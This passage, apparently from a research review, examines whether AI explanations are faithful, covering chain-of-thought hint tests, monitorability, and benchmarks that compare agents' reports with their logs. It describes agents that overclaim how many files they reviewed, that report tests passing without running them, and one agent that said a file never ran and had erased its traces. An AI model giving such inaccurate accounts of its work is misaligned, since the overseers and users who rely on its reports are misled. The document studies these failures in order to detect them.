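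The scores also depend on the type of hint. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5 per cent for appeals to consistency. In another study, by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Deciding whether a text "mentions" a hint is another source of error. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Differences of that size between studies may therefore come entirely from how the cases were classified.

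A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The figures don't establish this, because a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out many things, and a chain of thought can contain the keyword without identifying the hint as the reason for the answer. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer.

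Hint tests also need a control for answers that would have changed anyway. Models sometimes switch answers when the wording of a question changes slightly, and with four options, a third of random switches will land on the hinted one. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the hint is correct but loses points. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often such switches happen.

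### False or merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs so many operations that any readable explanation must leave most of them out. On this view, if an explanation doesn't mention the hint, that does not prove the reasons it gives are false.

Researchers ran hint tests on three small language models, and in every setting at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed. They then gave the failures two other tests. The first replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. A chain of thought passes if the answer changes, because that shows the text was contributing to the answer. In many settings more than 20 per cent of the failures passed, and in one setting 60 per cent did. The second test trains the model to forget one step of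 its reasoning at a time and checks whether its answer changes. In every setting for one of the models, at least half of the failures that could be tested this way passed.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each hinted question. If omission is only a matter of selecting what to include, some of the responses should mention the hint. Their measure estimates the chance that at least one of k explanations does:

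faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

One model's score approached 0.9 at k = 16 for hints attributed to a professor, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference for hints given as metadata or as black squares marking an option. The results therefore give the argument from incompleteness some support for the professor hints but hardly any for the other hints.

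Even the score near 0.9 could come from a model that rarely mentions the hint. If 40 responses switch and only four mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.88. Such a model can mention the hint, but someone who reads a single explanation won't see it mentioned nine times out of ten.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to write an argument for answer B that doesn't mention the remark, and the argument then leads the model to choose B. The chain of thought contributed to the answer, so it passes the test with the three dots. But a reader who sees only the argument will wrongly expect the model to choose B even without the remark. For anyone who uses the explanation to predict the model's behaviour, the omission is a serious fault, even if every sentence in the explanation contributed to the answer.

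A second objection to hint tests is that they may study written reasoning where the model needs it least. A model can often answer an easy question without writing anything first. In a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results and use them later, and the text then has to contain much of the information that determines the answer. A hint makes even a hard question easy, because the model only has to copy the letter it was given.

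*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models' answers depend on their chain of thought by adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it. The models relied heavily on the chain of thought in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, so a faithfulness score from one task is weak evidence about another. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they needed it less.

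Even when an agent needs the text it writes, some of that text may be unfaithful. An agent may depend on a written list of intermediate results and still leave out why it chose that approach. Task difficulty also does not predict the precision of explanations in any simple way. In Chen and colleagues' study, explanations were more precise on the task that the models found harder, but the two tasks differed in other ways too.

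Some researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect relevant behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. A chain of thought may record the model's computation imperfectly and still reveal that an agent is about to cheat on a test. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

### Comparing an agent's report with its log

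Agents that use tools leave a record that their own text can't change, which makes some of their explanations easier to test. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark based on such records. In its five tasks, which include auditing the security of a billing service and checking mathematical proofs, agents review collections of files and report how much they covered. Every collection is small enough to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

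The benchmark's software searches the log for lines that occur in only one file. A file counts as touched if at least one such line entered the agent's context, even if the agent read nothing else in it. A language model then compares the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It classifies the report as an admission if the agent discloses that its review was incomplete, an omission if the agent does not, and an overclaim if the agent claims to have read files it never touched.

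The table shows six of the 12 models and the total. The last three columns cover only incomplete reviews.

| Model | Touched every file | Admission | Omission | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
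| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Gemini refused three of the tasks, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.

The dispute over omissions also affects how these agents rank. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in all the rest. Grok therefore looks best if only false claims count, but Opus does if omissions count too. Smyth and colleagues count both as "misleading", a label that applies to 80.4 per cent of incomplete reviews. Counting these omissions is fairer than treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithful, because the users had asked the agents to describe the scope of their review.

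The researchers had planted defects in the files to find out whether the false reports mattered. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, so the false claim itself doesn't make an agent miss defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8 per cent of the time when they hadn't. Overclaiming is harmful because users don't know they need to check the files again.

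In a further experiment with six models, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The agents covered more files, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues caution that they made the tasks demanding on purpose and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

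A claim of success can also be uninformative when it is usually true. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate computer programs on the same 361 tasks. When the stronger agent claimed to have finished a task, it was right 80.7 per cent of the time. But it completed 80.3 per cent of the tasks and never declared failure, so a user who ignored its claims and always assumed success would have been right almost as often. The weaker agent was right 44.9 per cent of the time when it claimed success, but its claims gave users more information because it completed 31.3 per cent of the tasks and declared failure 142 times.

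*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for real work, and compared each agent's stated plan, log and final report. The reports referred to only 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. This figure understates what the reports covered, because the matching procedure links each claim to at most one action. "I read all the configuration files" would count as one action, however many files the agent read. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so even if all four claims were accurate, they could cover no more than 7 per cent of the log.

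The examples of unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported all tests had passed, but the log contained searches through the test files and no command to run them. Another reported it had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such step.

They also asked whether reports drift towards the original plan when the agent departs from it. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types, such as reading and writing, and calculated

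repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads another file instead of running the tests. If it reports carrying out the plan, the report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the index is 1/3.

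The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only when the agent leaves out or reorders planned steps, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, every series of steps that the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log. Repeating the calculation with reports swapped between sessions would show how large the correlation is when the reports are unrelated to the work.

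Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67 per cent of the claims and the human coder accepted 36 per cent, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Any benchmark that uses a language model to compare reports with logs needs a similar check.

Checking an agent's account of its actions requires a log, because the final state of the files may not show what happened. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked on projects containing a file that could run in place of the software module they meant to use. The file ran in 62 trials, but the agents reported the security problem in only 13 of them. In one report, an agent stated that the file had never run, although an independent log recorded 19 executions.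 In some trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the trace that the file left, so only the log showed what had happened.

A second report from the same agent may not help verify the first. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a structured record that the agent writes in the same response as its ordinary answer, and found that the record mirrored the answer's prose. Agreement between two accounts from the same agent is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

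### Rerunning the model to test its reasons

All these comparisons concern what an agent did. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a method that tests why a model did something by changing the input and running the model again. It starts with behaviour that occurred without any planted hint. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. A second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what makes the behaviour more or less common.

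In one case, a model misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 responses, so the misleading names were a cause of the mistake. In another case, a model invented a file name so that it could use a tool. The cause was an instruction to reply with no other text. Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

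Repeated runs matter because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15 points. They exclude edits that fall in between.

The researchers used these results to test whether a model has inside knowledge of its own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, both on themselves and on each other. If a model had special access to its own workings, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training, but it didn't. Earlier studies using hints had mixed results, so the question is not settled, but this experiment gives no reason to trust an agent's account of itself more than an outsider's.

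Training models to write better explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Success on hint tests may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

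Only about 9 per cent of the prompts in CHIVE's main collection came from agents' work. So far, few benchmarks rerun an agent partway through a long task to test its stated reasons. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) treats the choice of situations to test as an open question and recommends reporting inconclusive cases separately instead of counting them as passes or failures.

A tester could save a copy of the agent's whole environment before each important decision. Suppose an agent skips a folder during a review and explains that a note had marked its contents as obsolete. The tester would run the agent from the saved copy 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. If the agent skips the folder in 27 runs with the note and 26 without it, the note made almost no difference and the explanation is wrong. If it skips the folder in 27 runs with the note and only 3 without it,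 the explanation has good support. The copy has to be saved before the agent writes down its reason, because otherwise the agent would still have that reason in its context and might skip the folder because of it.
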